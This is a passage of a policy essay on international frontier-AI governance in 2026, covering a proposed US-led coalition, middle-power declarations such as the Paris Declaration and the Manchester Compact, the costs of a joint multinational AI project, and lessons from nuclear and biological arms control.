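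Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for something looser, an international forum that would set globally accepted standards for testing and analyse risks impartially. Some news coverage, such as PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026), blurred the difference by attributing the call for a coalition to all three men and comparing the plan to a NATO for AI. A testing forum does not have to deny chips to anyone, and it could even include China. But OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters afterwards, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), that the United States would lead the forum and that it would be for "the different democratic countries", which put OpenAI closer to the other two companies than Altman's own words had.

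The leaders were friendly to the idea. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to people familiar with the talks. Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron of France promised a platform for democracies to define standards for frontier models. Trump called the meeting excellent. Nobody made a binding commitment, and the G7 Research Group observed that it was unclear whether a framework without China could claim universal legitimacy.

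All three companies had a commercial interest in their proposals. Chip restrictions hold back their Chinese competitors, and Lehane presented agreed standards as a way for other countries to keep their access to frontier models, which would keep those countries as customers. Mutual defence would increase demand for military AI, and The Decoder noted that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had also filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June and released its Fable 5 model in the same week as Amodei's essay.

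Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was at the lunch and remained wary. He told Politico that a company can make itself unassailable in other countries by "owning the standards and enforcing them". Mensch has a stake too, because Mistral competes with the American companies for European customers.

These interests are a reason to examine the proposals closely, but they do not refute them. Some of the proposals would hurt Anthropic by letting the government block its releases. Anthropic's framework also exempts small developers, so it does not fit the common charge that big companies seek rules only they can afford. The charge of self-interest is stronger against the international parts of the plan, which would affect who can buy chips and whose standards other countries adopt.

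### What a club must offer

A coalition that reserves chips and models for its members is what economists call a club. William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) shows why a club might succeed where an open agreement fails. Cutting carbon emissions poses the same free-rider problem as making AI safer. Two countries can do better by cutting emissions together, since each then takes account of the harm to the other. As more countries join, however, the agreed cuts move further from what each would choose alone, and the temptation to leave grows. In Nordhaus's simplest model, ten identical countries end up in five separate pairs, with an average carbon price a fifth as high as it should be.

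He listed four conditions for a successful club:

- Members share something that has the character of a public good.
- Every member gains from the arrangement, after paying its dues.
- Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves.
- Nobody wants to leave.

Nordhaus then built a model of 15 regions in which members maintained a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. Without a tariff, no region joined. In one example, the other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25 a ton. With no tariff, the United States loses $8.2 billion a year by joining, because it already gets most of the benefit from the others' cuts. With a 4 percent tariff, it gains $44.1 billion by joining, because it avoids the tariff and profits from imposing it on the countries still outside.

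The same reasoning explains why chips are so important to Amodei's plan. Safety alone gives countries little reason to join or stay, because outsiders benefit from it too. In the earlier example of ten countries, any one country gained 7 by dropping out. If it would also lose access to chips worth more than 7, it would stay.

An AI club would be harder to run than Nordhaus's climate club in one respect. A small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, whereas refusing to sell chips or chipmaking equipment costs companies such as Nvidia and ASML revenue. Nordhaus warned about sanctions that hurt the countries imposing them, and gave European measures against Russian energy companies as an example. He also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which would be a risky assumption to make about China.

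A simple calculation shows what a state might weigh before it joins. Let *a* be the value of access to members' chips and models, and *p* the chance that a supplier government withdraws that access. Let *s* be the safety that the state's own compliance adds. It does not include the other members' precautions, since the state benefits from those either way. Let *c* be the cost of complying and *o* the value of what the state could get as an outsider. It joins if

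(1 − *p*)*a* + *s* > *c* + *o*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* = 6, *s* = 1 and *c* = 4.

| Chance of losing access (*p*) | Outside offer (*o*) | Value of joining | Cost of joining, including the lost offer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 | 4 | Joins |
| 0 | 2 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 | Joins |
| 0.25 | 2 | 4.5 + 1 = 5.5 | 6 | Stays out |

The state stays out when access is unreliable and it also has a decent alternative. If access is certain, it joins despite the alternative. With no outside offer, it joins as long as the chance of losing access is below one in two. An outside offer worth 2 lowers that threshold to one in six.

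Both problems are real. On 12 June 2026, five days before the lunch at Évian, the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both worldwide to comply. According to Euronews (2026), the cut-off caught European and other Western allies unprepared. Joining a coalition should reduce this risk, and Lehane offered to reduce it by promising "ongoing and continued access", but being a US ally had not protected countries in June.

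States also have offers from outside the club. On the day of the lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global AI cooperation organisation open to all countries, Quartz (2026) reported. The United States can also raise the value of staying out by selling to everyone. If outsiders can buy the same chips and models as members, *o* rises to 6 and the state has no reason to join. The American programme to export complete packages of AI technology would therefore weaken a club unless Washington reserved the best terms for members. Amodei dislikes this approach and criticises treating AI as an instrument of trade policy.

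A coalition could attract hesitant states by making its rules cheaper to follow. In the last row of the table, cutting the cost of compliance from 4 to 3 would lead the state to join. The saving might come from dropping duplicate paperwork or from weakening the tests, but the latter would defeat the coalition's purpose. Nordhaus found a similar trade-off. At medium tariffs, a target of $100 a ton produced a lower average carbon price than a target of $50, because so many countries preferred to pay the penalty.

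### Would it speed up a race with China?

Critics fear that the coalition would make AI more dangerous by pushing everyone to develop it faster. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, a response to Amodei's 2024 proposal, the physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

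If Chinese leaders believe that a hostile coalition is about to gain lasting military superiority, they have reason to build faster, test less and hide more of their work. Coalition members may then cut their own testing to stay ahead. A model that escapes human control could harm both sides equally, whichever is ahead.

In the 2024 essay, Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to get information past autocrats' censors. He imagined everyone being able to consult an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. Chinese officials could fairly read this as a plan to bring down their government. The 2026 essay is milder, but Amodei still wrote of putting democracies in a position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes.

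In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue that an all-out race poses serious risks to American security, and that states race because they expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They would try to deter conflict and make the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Amodei's image of Marines and swordsmen encourages the expectation they consider dangerous, whether or not the image is accurate.

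The coalition's supporters reply that the race already exists. Chinese companies were competing with American ones before anyone had formed a coalition, and without one the United States would keep racing, with less help from allies and no common rules. Amodei also argued in the 2025 interview that cheaper training makes chip controls more important, because a rival with a billion dollars' worth of chips can then build an even better model. A larger lead could also leave time for caution, since a coalition two years ahead could spend six months on testing and still be in front.

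This reply is only partly convincing. A race that has already started can still get faster, and a lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to work on safety. Trump did the opposite in May, when he called off the signing of his AI security order to protect America's lead. The common testing rules are therefore essential to the case for a coalition. If members agreed to share chips and drones but put off the rules on testing, they would take on most of the danger that Tegmark fears and gain little safety.

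Much also depends on what the two governments want. RAND has described the contest as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. But if leaders in Washington and Beijing came to fear hasty development more than they valued being first, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. A way to check on each other would then matter more to them than a lead. Amodei leaves China a way out of the race, since any country that meets the coalition's standards may eventually join. But those standards include giving up AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government would probably see as a demand to change its political system.

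## The case for middle powers acting without waiting for the United States

A US-led coalition would leave its other members exposed to sudden decisions in Washington, like the one that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026. Some governments and researchers therefore want the middle powers to start now, with whichever states are willing, and let the United States join later.

States without a frontier developer already bear the risks of frontier AI. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising such attacks, but a government facing these attacks has little reason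 to wait for the US Congress to act.

These states also have things that American developers need. *The Future's Not Set*, by the blogger guywj, repeats a list Judith Dada drew up in the Economist. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan makes other chipmaking equipment. Canada and Norway have energy, Germany has industrial data, and Britain has talent and security expertise. Together these countries are also a large market, and they have votes and friends in most international bodies.

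Waiting could weaken the middle powers' position, because the more their companies and ministries rely on American models, the more it would hurt to lose them. The columnist Gideon Rachman thinks smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse (*The trouble with the middle powers project*, The Straits Times, 2026). He takes that as a reason to doubt the middle powers project, but it is also a reason for these countries to act soon.

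### Twenty countries call for control

In September 2026 a group of leaders issued a joint statement just before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The official text is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders who have enough access to judge the risks.
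2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It would set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

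The leaders directed their demand for mandatory testing at companies, but only governments can make testing mandatory. They could start by requiring it in their own countries, since Schwab and colleagues found no such requirement in the countries they studied outside the EU. The third demand is more ambitious, but in it the leaders ask UN members only to "explore" a new institution.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as signatories, but the Finnish list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the count of 21 probably includes Finland twice. The 20 countries, several of which are not democracies, are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the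 Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

France is not on the list, and Stanciuc also names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Japan and India as absentees. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, not on behalf of the 27 member states, so her signature does not commit France. The statement stayed open for other leaders to endorse, so the total may have grown since.

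The list is broad but has few of the countries with leverage over the supply of AI. It includes Canada, which has Cohere, and the Netherlands, which has ASML, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which matter most in making chips and memory.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later France produced its own text, this time with companies among the signatories. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government's version is titled *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories cite the September statement as part of the groundwork.

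They first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and risk assessments. This would help smaller states most, because few of them could afford to test a frontier model themselves.

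The second commitment is that everyone involved in AI should be accountable according to their role. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with their existing practices, so a company could keep that promise without changing what it does. Their promise to build in ways of shutting models down is firmer. It applies during training and internal use as well as after release, which matters because a model could cause harm inside a company before any regulator has heard of it. It covers only operations within the developer's control, so it doesn't apply to copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

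Third, the signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and setting up early warning systems. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. They agree only to explore whether a joint mechanism for handling incidents would help.

Nine governments signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

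The United States, China, India and South Korea did not sign, and neither did the European Commission, Germany and fourteen other signatories of the September statement. Their absence does not show whether they refused, were still deciding or were never invited. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway are the only countries that signed both texts.

The missing companies matter at least as much. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord in September, but none of them signed in Paris, and neither did any Chinese developer. Google's absence stands out because Google DeepMind has its head office in London and the British government signed. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. Unlike the September statement, the Paris text includes promises from two of the leading developers, but no court can enforce them.

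### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham wants to go further during Britain's G20 presidency. He set out his plan at the Liaison Committee, where senior MPs question the prime minister, and in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). His immediate reason was a letter from the UK AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models. The institute "remain[ed] highly uncertain" but believed that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

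Burnham proposed four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact". The first is control, meaning that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The second is openness about risks, with developers reporting incidents quickly. The third would let independent experts check whether developers are managing the risks, and Burnham told the MPs that these experts might work inside the companies' laboratories. The fourth is that AI should be a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

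The first three guardrails overlap heavily with the Paris text, but the fourth may be harder to agree on. Burnham wants developers to concentrate powerful models in the hands of "good actors", but nobody can choose who downloads an open-weight model. The Paris signatories, including Mistral and Hugging Face, acknowledged the danger of people stripping out a model's safeguards but also defended the benefits of open-weight development. Unless the British say which models are too dangerous to release openly, the guardrail will be too vague to apply.

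The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Britain then takes over the presidency and has until the Manchester summit in November 2027 to negotiate the compact. Burnham is also offering the institute's expertise to other countries. Even if the talks fail, this could give governments without their own testers an informed opinion of a model. The latest British budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against AI-powered attacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

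Britain, unlike the Paris group, is trying to work with the great powers. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Burnham based his claim to be an "honest broker" on Britain's relationships with the EU, the United States and China. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of both the United States and China.

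Persuading both powers to join will be hard. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but, as Stanciuc notes, has called warnings that it threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX". His officials argued against new AI bodies throughout the American presidency of the G20, and the Carolina Principles that ministers adopted stress national sovereignty. Burnham has reduced the conflict by starting with technical standards, which need no new regulator. If either power refuses, he can still offer the same standards to willing states, though the result would look much like a longer Paris Declaration.

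### The comparison with Gordon Brown

Burnham hopes to follow the model of Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico. Brown brought rich countries together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. At the London summit in April 2009, leaders turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board.

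Brown had two advantages that Burnham lacks. In 2008 the financial crisis had already harmed nearly every country involved, and the United States also wanted international action. President George W. Bush hosted the first leaders' summit in Washington that November. Burnham has to persuade governments to act mainly on a forecast of harm, and the American government is the most reluctant of them.

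Many countries at Brown's summit also had large banks of their own. When the Financial Stability Board first listed the banks whose failure would threaten the world economy, in 2011, it named 29. Eight were American, and the other 21 were based in eleven other countries, including Britain, France, Japan, Germany and China. Each government could restrain some of the banks that worried the others, so each could bargain. A British minister who agreed to stricter rules for Barclays could ask for stricter rules for Citigroup in return.

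Few such trades are possible in frontier AI. Apart from the United States and China, hardly any G20 member has a developer whose restraint would make the others much safer. Britain has some influence over Google DeepMind, and France over Mistral, but most governments can offer only conditions on their own markets, supplies that developers need, or political support. These may be worth something, but the banking agreements depended on mutual restraint.

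The comparison is a better guide to the form an agreement might take. The Financial Stability Board's voluntary standards have survived several changes of government in Washington, and technical standards from the AI Security Institute could work the same way, though they would still depend on the United States choosing to adopt them.

### Building a model instead of regulating other people's

If middle powers have little say because they have no frontier developer, they could try to create one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes this. Its 29 signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a former chief scientific adviser to the Indian government, and researchers from the Paris Peace Forum, the Quebec institute Mila, the Technical University of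 Munich and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. They wrote as individuals, and no government has committed to the plan.

The term "bridge powers" refers to states with real research ability and computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. Such a state can depend on foreign models, whose owners may cut off access, copy its data or raise the price. If it limits its use of AI to avoid these risks, it may fall behind economically and militarily.

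Open-weight models only partly reduce middle powers' dependence on the leading AI states. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by three months in some abilities and more than six in others. Governments in the leading states may also stop companies from releasing the most capable open-weight models. National champions are expensive and duplicate each other's infrastructure. Abecassis and colleagues conclude that only a joint project could reach the frontier at a manageable cost and leave its members in control.

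The economic argument is that middle powers can share the cost of training a model, which stays the same however many countries use the result. Ten countries that each trained a model for $5 billion would spend $50 billion, but if they trained one together, they could each pay $500 million and all use it. The cost of running the model rises with the number of people using it, so each country can pay for its own use.

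The memo projects the cost of each year's most expensive training run and computing cluster by extending past growth. It assumes training-run costs rise 2.4-fold a year and cluster costs 1.9-fold.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

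These are prices for one training run and one cluster, not yearly budgets, and the training figures leave out salaries. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method has significant limitations, and they cite much higher forecasts. Amodei, for example, had expected runs to cost $5 to $10 billion by 2026, at least four times the figure Abecassis and colleagues give for that year.

The computing power for such a project mostly does not exist yet. In October 2025, by the memo's count, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), nearly fourteen times the 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. China had 231,000. The memo relies on European plans to close some of the gap, chiefly five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. EU commitments of more than €20 billion would pay for little more than one leading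 cluster at the 2028 price.

They are more confident about recruiting researchers. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. An ambitious public project might attract many of them home. But that number overstates how many could be recruited, because it would include, for example, a Canadian who has spent twenty years in California. Citation counts also favor older work, so the list may omit the engineers who know how to train today's largest models.

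The partners would set up a few core sites, share costs and licences, and give the managers freedom to decide quickly. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as evidence that states can do this. They also argue that the project could compete on reliability, since hospitals and banks want AI they can trust and control. Even if the project never reached the frontier, its members would have trained staff, good data and useful computing centres.

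### What staying at the frontier would cost

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, gave a far higher estimate after the June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he says a serious project might cost about $500 billion over four years. It would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The chips and secure data centres alone would cost $275–300 billion. Another $25 billion or so might buy the most useful half of the existing AI companies outside the United States and China, such as Mistral and Cohere. Leicht says his numbers could be off by a lot, but he is fairly confident of the order of magnitude.

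The Oxford memo's estimate covers the price of a single training run and a single cluster, while Leicht's covers what a developer needs to stay competitive, including failed experiments and the coding agents that now do much of the research. The memo also concedes that keeping up with the frontier would probably take significantly more investment than members have planned. The five gigafactories would supply perhaps a sixth of the chips that Leicht thinks necessary.

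Even $500 billion may be too little. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) forecasts the largest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters this year. Leicht replies that those companies need much of their capacity to serve customers, which a public project could largely avoid doing at first. But he also thinks every six months of delay adds at least $100 billion to the price.

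Besides money, the project would need advanced chips, many of which American companies sell, according to the memo's own notes. Leicht adds that it would need American coding agents, at least at the start. A project meant to end dependence on the United States would therefore begin by relying on American technology. Washington could withhold both the chips and the agents, and it would have a motive to do so. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Leicht asked why a government that had found Fable too dangerous for the open market would supply chips to foreigners building their own version.

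Another objection, on safety grounds, is that a new frontier developer would add a competitor to the race. Leicht notes that many safety advocates have been reluctant to support European models for this reason. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would instead attract researchers who care about safety and so push its rivals to improve. It could push them only if its model were good enough to worry them.

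### Leicht's case for governing deployment

Leicht does not expect the project to happen and would rather the middle powers tried something else. He does not think they should try to regulate American developers either. In his January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he argues that middle powers have too little leverage to influence how frontier models are built and should concentrate on how their own societies use them.

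Leicht argues that a company will not build a separate frontier model for every market, so a condition on selling in Europe changes how it trains the model for everyone. American officials therefore regard such a rule as an attempt to govern American companies from abroad. If the rule becomes a real burden, the developer can ask Washington for help, and Washington can retaliate over trade or defence. Leicht thinks regulating this way worked when technology regulation was a quiet subject for mid-level officials. Now that presidents follow it, he writes, the heyday of "governing the US from outside its borders is over".

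He is just as doubtful about the UN, which he says has no real power over an issue when a major power objects. He also thinks these efforts do harm, because Americans come to associate AI safety with European regulation and governments elsewhere suspect that safety advocates want to use national influence for a global cause.

He thinks middle powers have plenty to do at home. Criminals may attack rich middle powers early because their defences are weak and their citizens have money. A government that cannot change the models can still protect its hospitals, banks and power grid. It also needs an economic plan. The United States can tax AI companies' profits and redistribute them, but a country whose workers lose their jobs to American models may have no such profits to tax. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise argue that middle powers can lead in adapting frontier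 AI to their governments and economies.

Such a strategy requires reliable access to the best models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht proposed that a country host data centres for an American developer in return for a written guarantee of the same commercial access that American customers get. A gigawatt of capacity within one to two years might be enough to win the deal. He would negotiate with companies instead of the US government because the government can reopen a deal over an unrelated issue. In talks on a technology agreement with Britain, for example, the Americans brought up food safety standards. A developer with billions of dollars in foreign data centres would also have reason to lobby Washington not to cut off the host.

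The guarantee would not have helped in June, when Fable became unavailable in every market, including the American one. Leicht accepts this and says the deal is meant to protect against a different danger, in which American companies get powerful models and foreign companies do not. He thinks allies would also have to meet common security standards to get models that are restricted to selected organisations for security reasons.

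Other writers also prefer a more selective independence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends concentrating on AI for critical sectors such as transport, health care and telecommunications, where American platforms are less established and buyers care about more than price. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suggests that a country can specialise in part of the supply chain, align with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other states, or hedge by using AI from several countries.

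### Do middle powers have leverage after all?

Events since January give Leicht's critics some support. Twenty countries have asked for mandatory testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises in Paris. But most of the leading American developers stayed away from Paris while signing a similar document at the White House. They favored their own government, roughly as Leicht's argument would predict.

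Britain has had more success through expertise. The AI Security Institute tests American models, although no British law requires developers to take part. Companies cooperate partly because the results are useful to them, but they can limit that cooperation. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning Burnham, said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

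A harder problem for Leicht is that better defences at home do not deal with every danger. A bank can repair its software, but adopting AI wisely will not protect a country from an AI system that escapes human control. Even a purely selfish strategy may require influence over how developers build their models. A writer at Forethought, a research group, wants middle powers to preserve their economic and military leverage and use it to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. Leicht's programme has no way to secure this, because it deals with how AI is deployed rather than how models are designed.

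guywj answers the claim about leverage directly. Before spending $500 billion on a model, middle powers could pool their control of chipmaking machines, memory, energy and other inputs, and use it to bargain for access to American AI. He concedes that the record is poor. Even ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands almost no influence in negotiations over export controls, and it brought more American pressure. The United States could always respond in another area, such as defence or trade. His point is that each country has so far bargained alone.

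An example with invented numbers shows why a group of countries might do better than one acting alone, and how the group might fail. Suppose three countries want a concession that would lose the United States 28, and each supplies it with something worth 10. If one country threatens to cut off its supplies, Washington will accept a loss of 10 rather than 28. If all three make the threat together, Washington would lose 30 by refusing, so it does better to concede. But suppose Washington can persuade one of them to leave the group by offering a private deal worth 5. The other two can threaten only 20, so Washington would lose at most 25, including the deal, and it can refuse again.

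Leicht does not really dispute this reasoning. He wrote in January that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but that using it would be economically suicidal. Yet in the later interview, he relied on that leverage when he offered threats over chipmaking equipment as his main answer to how a joint project could get American chips. The disagreement is mostly about whether the countries could stay together and bear the cost. Leicht would prevent defections from a joint project by having members make large, nonrefundable payments at the start. guywj sees a bargaining coalition as a cheaper test of the same solidarity, because if it collapsed, its members would find out before borrowing hundreds of billions.

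No such coalition exists yet. Of the seven countries Dada lists as having useful assets, only Canada, the Netherlands and Norway signed both the September statement and the Paris Declaration. Germany signed only the statement, Britain and Japan signed only the declaration, and South Korea signed neither. None of the signatories threatened to withhold anything.

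## The case for rules that include China and every other state

Neither a US-led coalition nor a group of middle powers would have authority over China's developers. Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, treats this as the main weakness of Amodei's plan in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), a reply he wrote within days of Amodei's June essay. He welcomes the essay's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models, but he thinks that risks on the scale Amodei describes need rules for everyone.

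### Reach, verification and legitimacy

Ryan's first argument is that the harm from an engineered pathogen or an AI system beyond human control would spread beyond the coalition's borders. Many developing countries are among the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity, their cyberdefences are weak and their economies depend on a few digital platforms. Ryan complains that Amodei's essay mentions them only as possible recipients of the coalition's benefits.

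He also argues that inspectors need access to the places where the risk lies. Coalition members, who already trust each other to some extent, could inspect each other's laboratories but not the Chinese laboratories that worry them more. A government that can't see what its rival is training may assume the worst and be less willing to slow its own developers down.

His last argument, about legitimacy, is that states are more likely to follow rules they helped write. He thinks exclusion is especially awkward for democracies because they base their claim to lead on the idea that people should have a say in the rules they live under.

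These arguments do not all support the same membership. Most notable models come from the United States and China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the important developers. Reach and verification are therefore strong reasons to include China, but weaker reasons to include a country with no frontier developer to inspect. The case for including the other 190 or so states depends more on legitimacy. It is also practical, because a developer could move its training to any country that stayed outside.

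A supporter of the coalition can accept that harm crosses borders and still want to begin with democracies. If democracies test their own models properly, the world has fewer dangerous models, even if nobody tests China's. Amodei also hopes that every country will eventually join. He and Ryan disagree mostly about whether to begin with democracies, and in particular about whether outsiders would later accept rules they did not help write.

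### What nuclear inspectors achieved

Ryan points out that the nuclear age produced institutions that included rivals, as well as alliances. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War, and it opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The existing nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and all members kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

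The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, checks that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to build them. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with each state's records.

Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and then let inspectors check. Many other countries gave up the idea of a bomb because an ally promised to defend them, so the treaty deserves only part of the credit. It has also had serious failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared.

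The comparison helps Ryan less than it seems to, because the agency never policed the arms race between the superpowers. The treaty did not require them to accept inspections. They limited their arsenals through separate agreements, which they at first checked mainly with satellites. They could agree on non-proliferation because both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The closest AI equivalent would be a deal in which the United States and China kept frontier AI for themselves, which is what many middle powers fear. Ryan wants outside scrutiny of both countries, which would be harder to achieve.

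Amodei's supporters can also cite the treaty's history, which suggests that a major power can later come to accept rules that others wrote. China at first denounced the treaty as discriminatory but joined in 1992, 22 years after it came into force. However, the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most in 1968, helped negotiate it from the beginning.

### Why the talks on biological weapons failed

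The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. In the 1990s negotiators drafted a protocol under which states would declare certain laboratories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed.

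American officials said the visits would not catch cheats but would expose research on biological defence and the trade secrets of drug companies. Their objection was partly political, since the companies had lobbied hard, but cheating really was hard to detect. A laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with the same equipment, grow a dangerous agent from a tiny sample, and destroy it before inspectors arrive. Ryan concedes that verification in biology and cybersecurity has always been difficult, but he thinks this is a reason to start designing it early.

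### Which case AI resembles

Frontier AI has something in common with both.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredient | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Little beyond a sample and skilled staff | Many thousands of advanced chips, for training |
| What outsiders can detect | Large plants and traces of material | Very little | Large data centres, but not what they are computing |
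| Civilian use | Power stations, mostly with less enriched fuel | Vaccines and medicine, with the same equipment | Almost any office task, with the same model |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | A sample multiplies by itself | Anyone who has the file can copy it |

The scale of training is the part of frontier AI most like nuclear technology. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, describes governments as converging on a threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations for models that need special scrutiny. It mentions reference points near the lower figure in South Korea and China.

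An inspector might be able to find such a run because finishing it in a reasonable time takes so many chips. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 10²⁶ operations take about 2.9 million chip-days. That is a little over three months with 30,000 chips, or almost eight years with 1,000. The larger cluster would use about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes, and a government would struggle to hide a cluster that size from satellites and electricity records. The chips also come from very few factories.

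The rest of the problem is closer to biological weapons control. From outside, a data centre training a frontier model looks much like one running a model for customers. To judge whether a model is dangerous, testers need access to the model itself. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), says that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the trained parameters) and training processes. American companies would probably object as well, for much the same reasons drug companies gave in 2001.

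An agreement on how much computation each side uses would therefore be much easier to verify than an agreement on whether its models are safe, but it may become harder to verify over time. If developers halved the computation they needed for a given model every year, a model that takes 30,000 chips today would take fewer than 1,000 in five years. This strengthens Ryan's argument for starting soon.

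He proposes four steps. The UN General Assembly would start a process for verifying frontier AI, and the most exposed states would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. Arms-control specialists would help design checks that work between governments that do not trust each other. Finally, the power to certify the most dangerous systems, and to restrict them where necessary, would go to a body with broader legitimacy than any coalition. The General Assembly could take the first step without giving anyone new powers. The fourth step has no realistic chance at present, because Washington rejects global governance of AI and Beijing guards its models.

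### What the United Nations has done so far

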